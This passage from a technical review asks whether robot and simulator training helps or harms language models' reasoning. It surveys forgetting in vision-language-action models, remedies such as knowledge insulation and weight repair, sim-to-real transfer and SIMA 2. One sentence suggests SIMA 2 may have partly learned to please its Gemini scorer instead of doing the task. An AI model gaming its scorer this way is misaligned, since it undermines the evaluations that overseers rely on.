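|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | 1.7 billion | 3.10 | 60.4% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 2.1 billion | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| PaliGemma 1 | 2.9 billion | 3.51 | 55.3% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.8 billion | 4.04 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 31.1 billion | 4.08 | 44.8% | 46.8% |

On Calvin, the models that were better at answering questions about images also made better controllers. The other two benchmarks showed no apparent relation, and Kosmos-2, the smallest model and the worst on Calvin, came first on Simpler. Some of this is probably noise, since each model had only 96 trials on Simpler, which gives a score near 50% a standard error of about 5 points. But one of the models was eighteen times the size of Kosmos-2, so a strong effect of general ability should still have been visible.

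Extra training on questions about robot scenes did not help either. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on tasks such as pointing at objects, judging distances and predicting whether a grasp would succeed. One such dataset raised the model's score on that dataset's test by 60%. But all the fine-tuned versions did slightly worse than the original as controllers on Calvin or, at best, about the same.

Zhang and colleagues traced much of the problem to the vision encoder, the part of a VLM that turns an image into numbers. When they froze it, PaliGemma's Calvin score fell from 3.51 to 0.50. Freezing the part that represents words made almost no difference. In another experiment, they trained Qwen3-VL-4B to predict robot actions from real photographs, then froze its vision encoder and trained it as a controller. Its success rate on Simpler was 45.7% if the encoder had been allowed to change during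 the first stage and 28.0% if it had not. A model that skipped the first stage scored 27.6%. The numbers that help a model name a watering can are apparently not precise enough, or not the right kind, to guide a hand to its handle.

Models trained from scratch did very badly on Calvin and Simpler, so the language side contributes a good deal. But beyond a certain level, a model's skill at answering questions is a poor predictor of its skill at moving. All these tests were simulated, and a benchmark with more unusual requests might reward general knowledge more.

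### PaLM-E's claim of positive transfer

For the opposite direction, people often cite PaLM-E, a Google model that Driess, Xia and colleagues described in 2023. It had up to 562 billion parameters and learned from images, text and robot data together. The researchers reported "positive transfer", and the phrase has encouraged the idea that robot experience improves a model in general.

The claim covered only three kinds of robot planning: stacking and grasping objects in a simulator, pushing blocks around a table, and fetching things in a kitchen. PaLM-E produced the plan in words, and separate controllers carried it out. A model trained on the whole mixture planned better than one trained only on data from the task at hand. The robot tasks thus gained, mostly from web data and data from other robots. Only about 9% of the mixture was robot data.

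The 12-billion-parameter version of PaLM-E lost about 87% of its performance at generating language, while the largest version lost about 4%. The result for the largest version matters because later studies of forgetting used much smaller models, mostly of 3 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may forget less. PaLM-E also set a record on a test of questions about images that require outside knowledge, but its training included a great deal of image-and-text data, so the record is weak evidence about the effect of the robot data.

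### How a new action network damages the old one

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network is trained on new data. It can happen because of how training changes the network's weights. In each training step, the network makes a prediction and a formula measures the error. The training software then works backwards through the network to calculate how a small change in each weight would change the error. It uses these rates of change, called gradients, to shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

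Suppose engineers attach a new action expert to a VLM. Somewhere in the VLM, a number h represents the side on which the watering can's handle lies, with 1 for the right and −1 for the left. The model uses h to answer questions about the handle. The action expert multiplies h by a weight v to get a sideways movement, and in the demonstration the correct movement is 1. If the error is

E = ½ (v · h − 1)²,

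then the gradient that reaches the VLM is

dE/dh = (v · h − 1) · v.

The handle is on the right, so h = 1. The expert is new, so v starts as a random number. If v is 0.2, the gradient is (0.2 − 1) × 0.2 = −0.16, and training raises h. If v is −0.2, the gradient is (−0.2 − 1) × (−0.2) = 0.24, and training lowers h, towards "left". The VLM's value for h was correct in both cases, but in the second, training makes it worse because the untrained expert's v has the wrong sign. Training will eventually fix v, but by then it may have changed h and many other numbers that the VLM depended on.

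*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this kind of interference is probably why Physical Intelligence's π0 follows instructions badly. When told to put a spoon in a bin, π0 picked up a piece of rubbish instead. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of the field, also lists slower training among the effects of an untrained action expert.

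But the new expert can't be the only cause, because models without one forget too. Robot training rewards only correct movements, so if a weight helps the model read a label but slightly worsens its grip, training will change that weight even if the model then reads less well. Robot recordings also cover a narrow range of scenes and sentences, so the model gets little incidental practice at other skills.

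### How much the models forget

OpenVLA, an open model that outputs movements as tokens much as RT-2 does, has no separate action expert. In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared it with the VLM it came from. On TextVQA, a test of answering questions about writing in photographs, the VLM scored 42.5 and OpenVLA scored 0. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-VL on robot data alone cut its score on POPE, a test of whether a model can tell if a given object is in a picture, from 88.87% to 0.04%.

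Scores like these probably exaggerate how much knowledge is gone. A model that answered yes or no at random would get about half of the POPE questions right, so a score of 0.04% must mean that the model had almost stopped producing usable answers, perhaps because it wrote movement tokens instead. MolmoAct, the controller that Claude models supervised in the Anthropic study, shows a milder form of the same effect. In Hancock and colleagues' tests, it scored a respectable 57.5 on TextVQA but only 2.0 on AI2D, a multiple-choice test about diagrams on which random guessing would score much higher. Some of the knowledge may survive, but a model that can no longer express it is of little use as a reasoner.

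Robot training can also damage a model's vision. *MAPS* (2025) summarises earlier work in which it degraded a vision encoder until the depth maps computed from it lost nearly all their detail. Freezing the encoder would prevent this damage, but Zhang and colleagues found that a controller works badly if its vision encoder can't change.

### Mixing in images and text

One remedy is co-training, which means continuing to train the model on ordinary images and text alongside the robot data. Each batch then contains examples that penalise the model for forgetting. The method is expensive, and engineers have to find the right proportions by trial and error.

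The results of co-training vary widely. In the *TwinBrainVLA* experiments, training Qwen3-VL on equal amounts of robot data and questions about images did not prevent the loss. In *Bring Back Language to Actions*, Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5, which Physical Intelligence had co-trained, on VQAv2, a standard test of questions about photographs. It scored 8.2, while PaliGemma, its underlying VLM, scored 53.8. π0.5 did no better than π0-FAST, a related model that writes movements as compressed tokens, which scored 9.9. Xiaomi, however, claims in *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) that its co-trained model matches the underlying VLM on several general tests and on one test of reasoning about physical scenes, which suggests that a good mixture can work.

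*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) is compatible with these findings, although its title seems to contradict them. Continual learning means learning one task after another. A robot that remembers how to open a drawer after learning to fold a towel may still have forgotten how to describe either task.

### Blocking the gradients

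Knowledge insulation, Physical Intelligence's remedy, keeps the action expert's gradients away from the VLM. The expert reads the VLM's internal numbers through an operation called stop-gradient, written sg:

sg(x) = x when the network computes a movement

d sg(x)/dx = 0 when the training software computes gradients.

In the watering-can example, the expert still receives h = 1, but the gradient that reaches h is 0 whatever the value of v, so the expert has to learn to use the VLM's numbers as they are. *FineART* (2026) explains that the block changes which weights receive corrections but not what the model computes.

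By itself, this would leave the VLM untrained for controlling robots. Driess and colleagues found that a robot with a frozen VLM had a 0% success rate at folding shirts. They therefore train the VLM at the same time to predict movements as tokens. This is the same kind of task as predicting the next word, and it needs no untrained network. The tokens serve only for training, and the faster action expert produces the movements when the robot is working. The team also mixes images and text into the training data.

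The method clearly sped up training. On a table-clearing task, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach a similar level. The new model was also better at following instructions and at putting the right items in a drawer in a kitchen it had never seen. Its gains on standard benchmarks were small. On DROID, a set of tasks for a physical arm, it scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, each ±0.09, so the difference could be due to chance.

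These experiments measured whether the robot followed instructions, which is only indirect evidence of what the language model retained. They also showed that the block isn't always necessary, since a version without it could also follow instructions well when the training included images and text.

### Writing actions in ordinary language

Hancock and colleagues tried to make robot data resemble the text that a VLM was trained on. They used Gemini 2.5 to relabel each recording of a robot arm with a sub-task ("move to the carrot"), a rough direction, and distances written as ordinary numbers. They then trained the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on this text using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them.

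The resulting model, VLM2VLA, kept most of its abilities. Its TextVQA score fell from 68.9 to 64.9, and its score on MMMU, which has university-level questions with images, fell from 46.0 to 42.7. The robot could also use knowledge from the original model. When asked to pick up the item above Ash Ketchum, a Pokémon character who doesn't appear in the robot data, it succeeded in 60% of 30 trials.

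A comparison version of VLM2VLA was trained identically, except that it wrote digits with the ten tokens Gemma was least likely to use. It answered questions about as well as VLM2VLA, so LoRA was mainly responsible for preventing the forgetting. But it completed the Ash Ketchum task only half as often, so ordinary language seems to have helped the model connect its knowledge with its movements.

This approach loses speed and dexterity. VLM2VLA took a median of 6.1 seconds to produce each set of movements, could not rotate the gripper, and needed Gemini to detect when each sub-task was finished. The model in *VLA-0* (2025), another unmodified VLM that writes its movements as text, was also slow on the Jetson Thor. OpenVLA, which was trained on far more robot data, was still the best at the simple task of picking up a carrot.

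### Putting the lost abilities back

Aissi and colleagues repaired models after the damage had happened. They subtracted PaliGemma's weights from those of π0.5, which gives the total change that robot training had made, and split this change mathematically into many independent components. Each component gets a dial α between 0 and 1:

repaired weights = PaliGemma's weights + Σ αₖ · componentₖ

The model is PaliGemma when every dial is at 0 and π0.5 when every dial is at 1. The researchers trained the dial settings so that the model would describe images like PaliGemma and move like π0.5. The repaired model scored 48.7 on VQAv2 and did almost as well as π0.5 on LIBERO, the simulated kitchen tasks.

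Coarser methods failed. Averaging PaliGemma's weights with those of π0-FAST produced a model that scored 21.7 on VQAv2 and never succeeded at the robot tasks. With π0.5 and one mixing coefficient per layer, VQAv2 reached 38.2, but robot success stayed below 7%. The coefficients were set using LIBERO data, so the robot scores may be too high. Even so, the finer method's result shows that a network with about 3 billion parameters has room for most of both abilities. Much of the forgetting must therefore come from how engineers train these models, and better training could in principle avoid it.

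| Model | Protection against forgetting | Questions about images, before → after | Robot result |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST (Aissi and colleagues) | none | VQAv2: 53.8 → 9.9 | 80% on LIBERO |
| π0.5 (Aissi and colleagues) | co-training | VQAv2: 53.8 → 8.2 | 91% on LIBERO |
| π0.5, repaired (Aissi and colleagues) | one dial per component | VQAv2: 53.8 → 48.7 | 90% on LIBERO |
| VLM2VLA (Hancock and colleagues) | ordinary language and LoRA | TextVQA: 68.9 → 64.9 | 60% on the Ash Ketchum task |

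The LIBERO figures are averages over three sets of tasks. They are not comparable with the result in the last row, which comes from a physical arm.

### Letting movement shape the whole model

Insulation is based on the assumption that the action expert's gradients do more harm than good. The robotics company X Square Robot takes the opposite view in the *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026). Its model starts from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, so it doesn't learn language from scratch, but training on movement data can change the whole model. Training reduces three errors at once: those in predicting movements as tokens, predicting text about images, and generating continuous movements by flow matching. The action expert's gradients reach the VLM.

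The company compared four ways of training on five tasks with physical robots. The scores give credit for partly finished tasks:

| Training method | Average progress |
|---|---|
| all three errors, no block | 57.0% |
| block at first, then removed | 49.6% |
| no movement tokens | 36.6% |
| block throughout (knowledge insulation) | 31.9% |

This contradicts Physical Intelligence's result. If the random weights of a new expert were the main danger, blocking the gradients at first and letting them through later should have worked best, and it didn't. Models trained with each of the four methods answered questions about images about equally well, so blocking the gradients protected very little here. Both companies still found that movement tokens help a great deal. They disagree about the flow-matching gradients. X Square Robot measured that these account for only about 5% of the change to the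 VLM after the early stage of training, and it is surprising that such a small share matters so much. The companies used different tokens, robots and base models, and each found its own method best, so an outside comparison is needed.

The same caution applies to the company's other results. After extra training on 15 tasks, WALL-OSS-0.5 averaged 60.5% progress, compared with 43.0% for π0.5 and 33.4% for NVIDIA's DreamZero, although DreamZero had beaten π0.5 in NVIDIA's own tests. Without extra training, WALL-OSS-0.5 averaged 51.1% on 17 tasks. It sorted blocks perfectly but made only 9% progress on plugging in a charger.

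Compared with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the model scored 15.0 points lower on RealWorldQA, which asks about photographs of everyday scenes, and 5.5 points lower on ERQA, which tests reasoning about physical scenes. The report's summary nevertheless says that movement training does not erode the model's understanding of images and language. The model scored 11.0 points higher at choosing where to place objects and 21.8 points higher at locating the object a robot should handle. The company made the object-locating test itself, from robot recordings.

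### What robot data do for reasoning

At the sizes tested, robot data usually harm a model's general ability to answer questions, but careful training can preserve most of it. The evidence that robot data improve reasoning is weak. VLM2VLA improved on three of twelve tests, including one about reading charts, where its score rose from 55.1 to 58.3. But the version with rare tokens learned from the same movements, and its score on that test fell to 41.8, so the movements themselves probably didn't cause the improvement.

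WALL-OSS-0.5's gains at locating and placing objects are more plausibly an effect of robot experience, since they concern what the robot does. But they don't show that movement taught the model anything. X Square Robot also trained it on 12 million questions and answers made from the company's robot recordings, many of them about where things are. The company added these because earlier versions had lost much of their understanding of images from a robot's viewpoint. Isolating the effect of movement would require training a copy on the questions alone. Scores on RealWorldQA, a test on which a body might be expected to help, fell for both WALL-OSS-0.5 and VLM2VLA.

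Most of these tests are questions about what is in a picture and need only a step or two of reasoning. A model could score lower on them because its vision got worse, even if it could still work through a long argument just as well. Tests of mathematics or planning in words, given before and after robot training, would better measure changes in reasoning.

The small amount of robot data may also limit what a model can learn from it. Xiaomi says it trained its Xiaomi-Robotics-1 model on more than 100,000 hours of real-world manipulation, two hundred times as much as the first Helix. According to *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, this is largely "embodiment-free" data, which people can record without a robot. If one second of movement takes 50 tokens, a plausible figure for compressed movements, then

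100,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 50 tokens = 18 billion tokens.

Language models train on trillions of tokens, and 18 billion is less than 2% of one trillion. A thousand robots working eight hours a day would need almost two years to record a trillion movement tokens. The comparison is rough because the video contains far more data than the movements, though much of that data repeats from one frame to the next.

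So little data can do so much damage because the model sees it last and in high concentration. During WALL-OSS-0.5's robot training, movement examples outnumbered image-and-text examples by nine to one, almost the reverse of PaLM-E's mixture. *DM0* (2026) describes a model whose developers try to avoid this abrupt change in data by mixing web text, driving scenes and records of robots at work from the beginning of the VLM's training. To show that this helps reasoning, they would need to compare the model with one that had the same training without the robot records.

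## Does experience in a simulator improve general reasoning?

Physical robots gather experience slowly, but a data centre can run thousands of simulated robots at once. If experience with a body improves reasoning, most of that experience will probably have to come from simulators. Moravec hoped for this improvement when he planned robots that would rehearse their chores in simulation.

People who say that simulators help often mean different things. Practice in a simulator may improve how a controller moves a physical robot. It may improve a model's answers about physical scenes, such as whether a full watering can will tip over. It may also improve reasoning with no physical content, such as mathematics. A system can gain one of these abilities without the others, so a robot that walks well after simulated training is not evidence that such training improves mathematical reasoning.

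### Controlling physical robots

A simulated watering can has exactly the friction that an engineer typed in, and a real one doesn't. Suppose a gripper holds a 1 kg can between two fingers, each pressing with force F. Friction holds the can up if

2 · μ · F ≥ m · g

where m is the mass, g is 9.81 m/s² and μ is the coefficient of friction, which is higher for rough surfaces than for slippery ones. If μ is 0.5 in the simulator, each finger has to press with at least 9.8 newtons, and a controller trained there has no reason to press much harder. If the real can is wet and μ is 0.3, each finger needs 16.4 newtons, so the can slips.

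Domain randomisation deals with this by changing the simulator from one attempt to the next. Software draws the friction, the masses and the motor strengths at random, and often the colours and lighting too. Training then looks for a single policy that does well on average:

best policy = argmax over π of E[ score(π, ξ) ]

Here π is a policy, ξ is one random draw of all these values, and E is the average over many draws. As μ rises from 0.25 to 0.75, the force needed falls from 19.6 to 6.5 newtons. A policy that can't tell how slippery the can is has to press with nearly 20 newtons to be safe, which might crush a thin plastic can. A policy with a memory can start gently and press harder if the can begins to slide. Random variation therefore rewards the network for learning to test its surroundings while it works.

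The best-known example is OpenAI's robot hand. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained networks only in simulation, then used them to turn a real cube with a five-fingered robot hand. Their software made the random variation in the simulator harder as training went on. Policies with a memory showed clear signs of adapting during an attempt, as in the example of the can. The hand solved fully scrambled cubes only about a fifth of the time. An ordinary cube-solving algorithm chose the turns and the trained policy only carried them out, so this was an achievement in control, not puzzle solving.

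Companies now use simulators to train commercial robots. *Robotics will not have a clean Llama moment* (Jayaraj, 2026) reports that Agility Robotics used NVIDIA's simulator to train a whole-body controller for its humanoid Digit. The network has fewer than a million parameters and got decades of simulated practice in several days. Jayaraj gives no success rates, so this example doesn't show how well the method works.

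Simulators still get many physical details wrong. Jayaraj, who runs hardware engineering at an agricultural robotics company, describes a small four-legged robot that turned cleanly to the right but dragged its feet when turning left. The program was symmetric, but the legs had ended up in different parts of their motors' range and loaded the body differently. A simulator that gives the robot two identical sides would miss this. Randomisation helps only with variation that engineers thought to include, and a working machine keeps changing as its tools wear and its calibration drifts. Jayaraj recommends measuring friction, motor response and centre of mass instead of assuming them, and still testing on the real machine. His article is an opinion piece, but the problem he describes is a familiar cause of the sim-to-real gap.

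Contact is difficult to simulate because a tiny error can have a large effect. If a simulated finger stops a millimetre short of a can, the force on the can is zero instead of 10 newtons. Soft materials are even harder. Six numbers describe a rigid can's position and orientation, but a towel can bend almost anywhere, so a simulator has to approximate it with many linked points. Engineers also rarely know the cloth's exact stiffness and friction. This is probably one reason simulated training has worked better for walking than for folding laundry.

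Digit's controller is far too small to be a language model, so its decades of practice are evidence only about movement. To find out whether a simulator improves reasoning, researchers have to connect the simulator to a reasoner.

### Consulting a simulator before answering

The simplest way to connect a language model to a simulator is to leave the model unchanged and let it look up what would happen. *Mind's Eye* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2022) tested this on questions about falling, colliding and sliding objects. One type of question asks which of two baseballs lands first if they are thrown horizontally from the same height at different speeds. (They land together.) GPT-3, a leading language model at the time, answered 38.2% of the questions correctly after seeing five examples.

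Liu and colleagues then trained a smaller language model to translate each question into a scene for MuJoCo, a physics simulator. MuJoCo ran the scene, and a program added the outcome to the question as a hint, for example that both baseballs take the same time to land. GPT-3's score rose to 84.2%.

The researchers also gave GPT-3 bad hints. When the hint described the wrong quantity, such as acceleration in a question about velocity, the score fell to 54.3%. When it gave the wrong outcome, the score fell to 39.6%, almost the same as with no hint. So the gain depended on correct simulation results, not just on a longer prompt.

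But the test strongly favoured the method. MuJoCo had also produced the official answers, and a hint like the one about the baseballs nearly states the answer. The translating model had trained on 200,000 examples built from templates for the same 39 types of question, and questions outside a benchmark don't follow templates. The score therefore mainly measures how well one model could set up a familiar scene and how well the other could use a hint.

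More importantly, this is tool-calling, much like Gelernter's geometry program. GPT-3's weights never changed, so without MuJoCo it would score 38.2% again. The result is a good argument for giving reasoners access to simulators, but it isn't evidence that they learn from them.

Later work applies the same idea to images. *MindJourney* (2025) describes a vision-language model that uses a world model, here a network that generates views of a scene from other positions. If asked what somebody standing by the sofa would see on their left, the vision-language model can use the world model to generate views from several positions, then keep the most informative ones before it answers. Without further training, this raised the scores of four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, on a test of spatial reasoning. The method in *WorldMind* (2026) passes the model the simulation's internal numbers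 instead of finished pictures. The world model has to fill in what the original photograph didn't show, so an imagined view may contain a door that isn't there.

### Training on simulated housework

In *Language Models Meet World Models*, Xiang, Tao and colleagues (2023) did change the weights, by training language models on experience from VirtualHome, a simulated household. They collected it in two ways. A search program looked for plans that completed a chore, earning 2 points for each part of the goal it achieved and losing 0.1 for each step. Separately, simulated people wandered about and acted at random while the software recorded where every object went. The researchers turned these records into written exercises, such as counting the objects on a table or listing the rooms an apple had passed through, and trained the models to answer them correctly.

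To limit forgetting, they combined LoRA with a penalty called elastic weight consolidation:

total error = error on the exercises + λ · Σ Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is a weight's original value, θᵢ is its new value, Fᵢ is an estimate of how important the weight was for ordinary language, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Changing a weight by 0.1 adds λ to the error if Fᵢ is 100, but only 0.01λ if Fᵢ is 1. The model therefore learns mostly by changing weights that matter little for its earlier abilities.

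After training, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, improved from 30.4% to 67.0% at counting and from 33.9 to 98.7 at tracking objects. ChatGPT, a much stronger model at the time, scored 59.5 at tracking. GPT-J became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. The trained models also improved on most of the tests the researchers chose from bAbI, an independent set of short reasoning questions.

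Much of the gain came from practising the same kind of question. The researchers trained a smaller model, GPT-Neo, leaving out one type of exercise at a time. Its tracking score was 30.8 before any training, 29.9 after training without the tracking exercises, and 85.9 after training with them. Counting, however, improved more when the counting exercises were left out, so the model must have learned some of this skill from the other exercises.

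It is also unclear how much the simulator contributed. A story in which Tom carries an apple from the kitchen to the living room requires no physics, and a short program with a list of rooms and objects could write thousands like it. Xiang and colleagues mainly compared their models with the original versions, ChatGPT and other ways of limiting forgetting. None of these comparisons separates the effect of the simulator from that of more text about apples and rooms. The search program and the wandering people also acted in the household in place of the language models.

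*Dyna-Mind* (2025) trains a model on its own attempts. The researchers first build a tree of possible actions and their actual results, and teach the model to write out what would follow from each option before choosing one. Reinforcement learning then rewards actions that turn out well, using feedback from the intermediate results as well as the final one. The paper reports better planning in Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes), simulated household tasks and Android phone apps. Phone apps have no weight or friction, so the method probably teaches a general habit of looking ahead more than physics. All of these tests involve acting in an environment, so they don't show whether the habit carries over to mathematical proofs.

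### Arcade games and mathematics

*Play to Generalize* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of transfer to mathematics. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, on two simple games. In Snake, the model sees a 10-by-10 board and has to name the best and worst next moves. In Rotation, it sees two pictures of an object and has to decide whether the rotation between them is 90 or 180 degrees. The model wrote out its reasoning and got a reward of 1 for a correct answer, plus 0.1 for using the right format. Neither game included mathematics problems or worked solutions.

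The researchers then tested the model on mathematics problems with images, arithmetic about scenes made of blocks, and geometry. They also trained several variants on Snake alone to find out what caused the gains. MM-Eureka, in the last row, started from the same model but was trained on mathematics problems.

| Training (Xie and colleagues) | Mathematics with images | Block scenes | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
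| none | 47.7 | 54.9 | 44.8 |
| Snake and Rotation | 50.6 | 81.7 | 57.1 |
| Snake | 49.4 | 82.6 | 55.0 |
| Snake without instructions on how to think | 48.0 | 80.4 | 50.1 |
| Snake described only in words | 48.5 | 80.1 | 50.3 |
| Snake with random moves marked as correct | 47.5 | 55.4 | 47.5 |
| Snake, copying given answers without reinforcement learning | 38.0 | 71.5 | 32.1 |
| mathematics problems (MM-Eureka) | 50.1 | 79.3 | 28.4 |

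The version with random labels got the same boards and the same practice at writing answers but hardly improved on average, so the model must have learned something from correct feedback about the game. Better vision isn't the main explanation, because the model gained nearly as much when it played from written descriptions.

The largest gain was on block scenes, but MM-Eureka gained almost as much on them from training on mathematics problems, so this gain does not depend on games. Reinforcement learning on many kinds of problem may simply get this model to work through such questions more carefully.

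The gain in mathematics is small, and much of it depends on the prompts used in training. Xie and colleagues gave the model instructions that GPT-4o had written, for example to find the nearest apple by calculating Manhattan distances (the number of squares across plus the number up or down). Training on Snake raised the mathematics score by 1.7 points with such instructions and by only 0.3 without them, so some of the transfer may come from practising arithmetic with coordinates. Consistent with this, Snake helped most with questions about coordinates and algebraic expressions, and Rotation with questions about angles and lengths.

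The comparison with mathematics training also needs care. Xie and colleagues report that their model beat MM-Eureka by 28.7 points on geometry. But MM-Eureka scored 3.8 on one of the two geometry tests, on which the untrained model scored 45.6. A drop that large looks more like a problem with the format of its answers than a loss of geometric ability. On the other mathematics tests, MM-Eureka and Xie and colleagues' model scored about the same, which is still impressive for a model trained on Snake.

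The study provides little evidence about what a body adds to reasoning, though. A separate program had played the games of Snake beforehand, and the model judged positions from the recordings. In the rotation task, the model answered a question about two pictures. Neither task involves weight, friction or a hand that can miss. The results are better evidence that easily produced puzzles with automatic scoring can improve reasoning about diagrams.

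### SIMA 2 and Genie 3

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 comes closer to having a body. It controls a character in three-dimensional video games, seeing only the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. The researchers started with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small general model, and trained it mostly on recordings of people playing (*SIMA 2*, SIMA Team, 2025). They then added reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for its own actions. Without this training, Flash-Lite succeeded at only 3.2% of the game tasks and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%, while SIMA 2 came close to the level of experienced human players.

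The team also checked what happened to the model's other abilities. The table gives changes relative to the original model's score:

| Test (SIMA Team) | After copying human play | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| AIME, competition mathematics | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| GPQA Diamond, hard science questions | −16.3% | −19.5% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | −4.0% | −8.4% |

An original AIME score of 60, for example, would have fallen to about 45 and then recovered to about 51. The SIMA Team calls these losses minor, which is fair for a model that learned to play games almost from nothing, but generous for a 15% loss in mathematics. The team had also mixed ordinary Gemini training data with the recordings and considered this crucial for keeping the model's original abilities.

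SIMA 2's AIME score fell when the model copied other people's play, then rose when it learned from its own actions. Xie and colleagues found a similar contrast with Snake, where copying answers made the model worse at mathematics and reinforcement learning made it better. But SIMA 2's science and programming scores fell further during reinforcement learning, and an AIME exam has only 15 questions, so a few answers can change the score a good deal. The results show that a reasoner can learn to act while keeping most of its reasoning ability, but not that acting improves reasoning.

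SIMA 2 did transfer what it learned to new worlds. Genie 3, another Google DeepMind model, generates realistic scenes that a player can move through. SIMA 2 practised in generated city scenes, where one Gemini model set the tasks and another scored the attempts from 0 to 100. Scores on the practice tasks often rose by 25 points or more, and SIMA 2 also improved on most of the tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised. These were mainly navigation tasks, such as walking to a red mushroom. The improvement therefore shows transfer from one kind of movement to another, and navigation avoids most of the physical contact that simulators model inaccurately. SIMA 2 may also have learned partly to do what Gemini scores highly, although the team had adjusted the scoring to agree with human preferences.

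### Held and Hein's kittens

SIMA 2's two stages of training differ in who chose the actions. The psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein isolated that difference in a 1963 experiment on kittens. They raised pairs of kittens in the dark, except for a few hours a day in a small carousel with striped walls. One kitten wore a harness and could walk around. The other rode in a basket at the opposite end of a pivoted bar, which turned it whenever the first kitten moved. Both saw the stripes change in much the same way, but only the first kitten caused the changes by walking.

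Held and Hein then tested how well the kittens could guide their movements by sight. The active kittens stretched out their paws when lowered towards a table, and they avoided the side of a glass surface that seemed to have a deep drop beneath it. The passive kittens did neither reliably, so seeing the same things was evidently not enough to develop these responses. They recovered within days of being free to walk around in the light.

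The experiment is good evidence that active experience matters for control, but it doesn't show that the passive kittens were worse at thinking. They may also have learned something misleading, since any steps they tried to take in the basket had no effect on what they saw.

A language model that trains on recordings has an advantage over the passive kittens, because the recordings can include actions as well as images. In principle, it can learn from them what each action does, but only for actions that somebody took. If everyone in the recordings carries a full watering can slowly, the recordings don't show what happens when someone runs with it. A model that can act can try running, and it can choose the experiments that would correct its own mistakes. If acting has a special benefit for reasoning, this ability to experiment is a likely source of it.

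### An experiment that would decide it

None of these studies separates the effect of acting from those of extra training, better vision and more text about the same scenes. Researchers could do so by training several copies of one vision-language model with equal amounts of computation:

| Copy | What it does in training | What a better result for the active copy would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Active | chooses movements in a simulator and gets a reward when a task succeeds | – |
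| Passenger | watches the active copy's attempts, including its commands, and predicts what happens next | choosing the actions helps |
| Viewer | answers questions about still images from the same attempts | the benefit isn't only better vision |
| Reader | answers questions about written accounts of the same attempts | the benefit isn't only text about the scenes |
| Puzzle solver | solves word puzzles with no physical content | the benefit isn't only more practice at solving problems |

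All five copies should learn by reinforcement learning. In Xie and colleagues' experiments with Snake, the difference between reinforcement learning and copying answers was 15 points on average. If only the active copy learned by reinforcement learning, this difference could easily hide the effect of acting or be mistaken for it.

Each copy would take the same tests before and after training: questions about physical scenes shown in pictures, the same questions with the scenes described in words, and text-only problems in mathematics and logic. If the active copy improved more than the passenger on logic problems, that would be evidence that acting improves general reasoning. If it did better only on physical questions, it would have learned about objects from the simulator. If all five copies improved equally, the cause would be the extra training.

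The tests would have to be large. For a model that gets about half the answers right, the standard error of the difference between two copies is roughly

√(0.5 / n)

where n is the number of questions. With 30 questions, that is 13 percentage points. To make a 2-point difference twice as large as the standard error, the researchers would need about 5,000 questions, or somewhat fewer if they compare the copies question by question. They would also have to repeat the training several times, because two runs of the same training can end with different scores.

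Another copy could practise in a simulator with the wrong physics, such as one where heavy objects fall faster. If it gained as much in mathematics as the active copy, the benefit would come from planning and feedback, and accurate physics would be unnecessary. A company could then use Snake or a made-up world instead of an expensive simulation of a kitchen.

### The objection from mathematics

The main objection to the idea that reasoning needs physical experience is that, by 2026, language models without bodies were getting very high scores on hard mathematics tests. Developers don't publish all their training data, so some of these models may have learned from robots or simulators. But the improvement had begun earlier, with models that learned only from text. Xie and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1 as one that improved its reasoning through reinforcement learning.

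The usual reply, that bodies could still be useful for other kinds of reasoning, is logically correct and has some support from the robot tests of 2026. Language models that were good at mathematics still misjudged where a plate was or how far they had turned. Text is a poor source for some of this knowledge because, as Liu and colleagues point out, people rarely write down everyday facts that seem too obvious to mention. For example, few people would write that a full watering can tips forward if you lift it by the spout.

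But the same tests weaken the case for broad transfer. If years of progress in mathematics did not give models a reliable sense of space, there is little reason to assume a better sense of space would make them much better at mathematics. The two abilities may overlap only in problems that involve coordinates, angles or shapes, which is where Xie and colleagues found their gains.

A developer who wants a model to improve at mathematics can spend the computing time a simulator would use on mathematics problems instead, which are plentiful and easy to score. A simulator would be worth using for that purpose only if the model learned something from it that it couldn't learn from those problems. Simulators are more likely to help with questions about objects, space and the effects of actions, where written data are scarcer and a simulator can check the answer.

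## Does a reasoner need a body to understand what its words refer to?

A language model may correctly answer that a full watering can tips forward if somebody lifts it by the spout, but this doesn't settle whether the model's words refer to watering cans. A gardening book could contain the same sentence, and its words refer to watering cans only because people write and read them that way. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether a language model is in the same position as the book, and whether a camera or a body would change this.

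Reference, the relation between a word and the thing it picks out, is easy to confuse with understanding. Understanding is usually taken to require more, though people disagree about what. Some of the best-known arguments work much better for one than for the other.

### Words that lead only to other words

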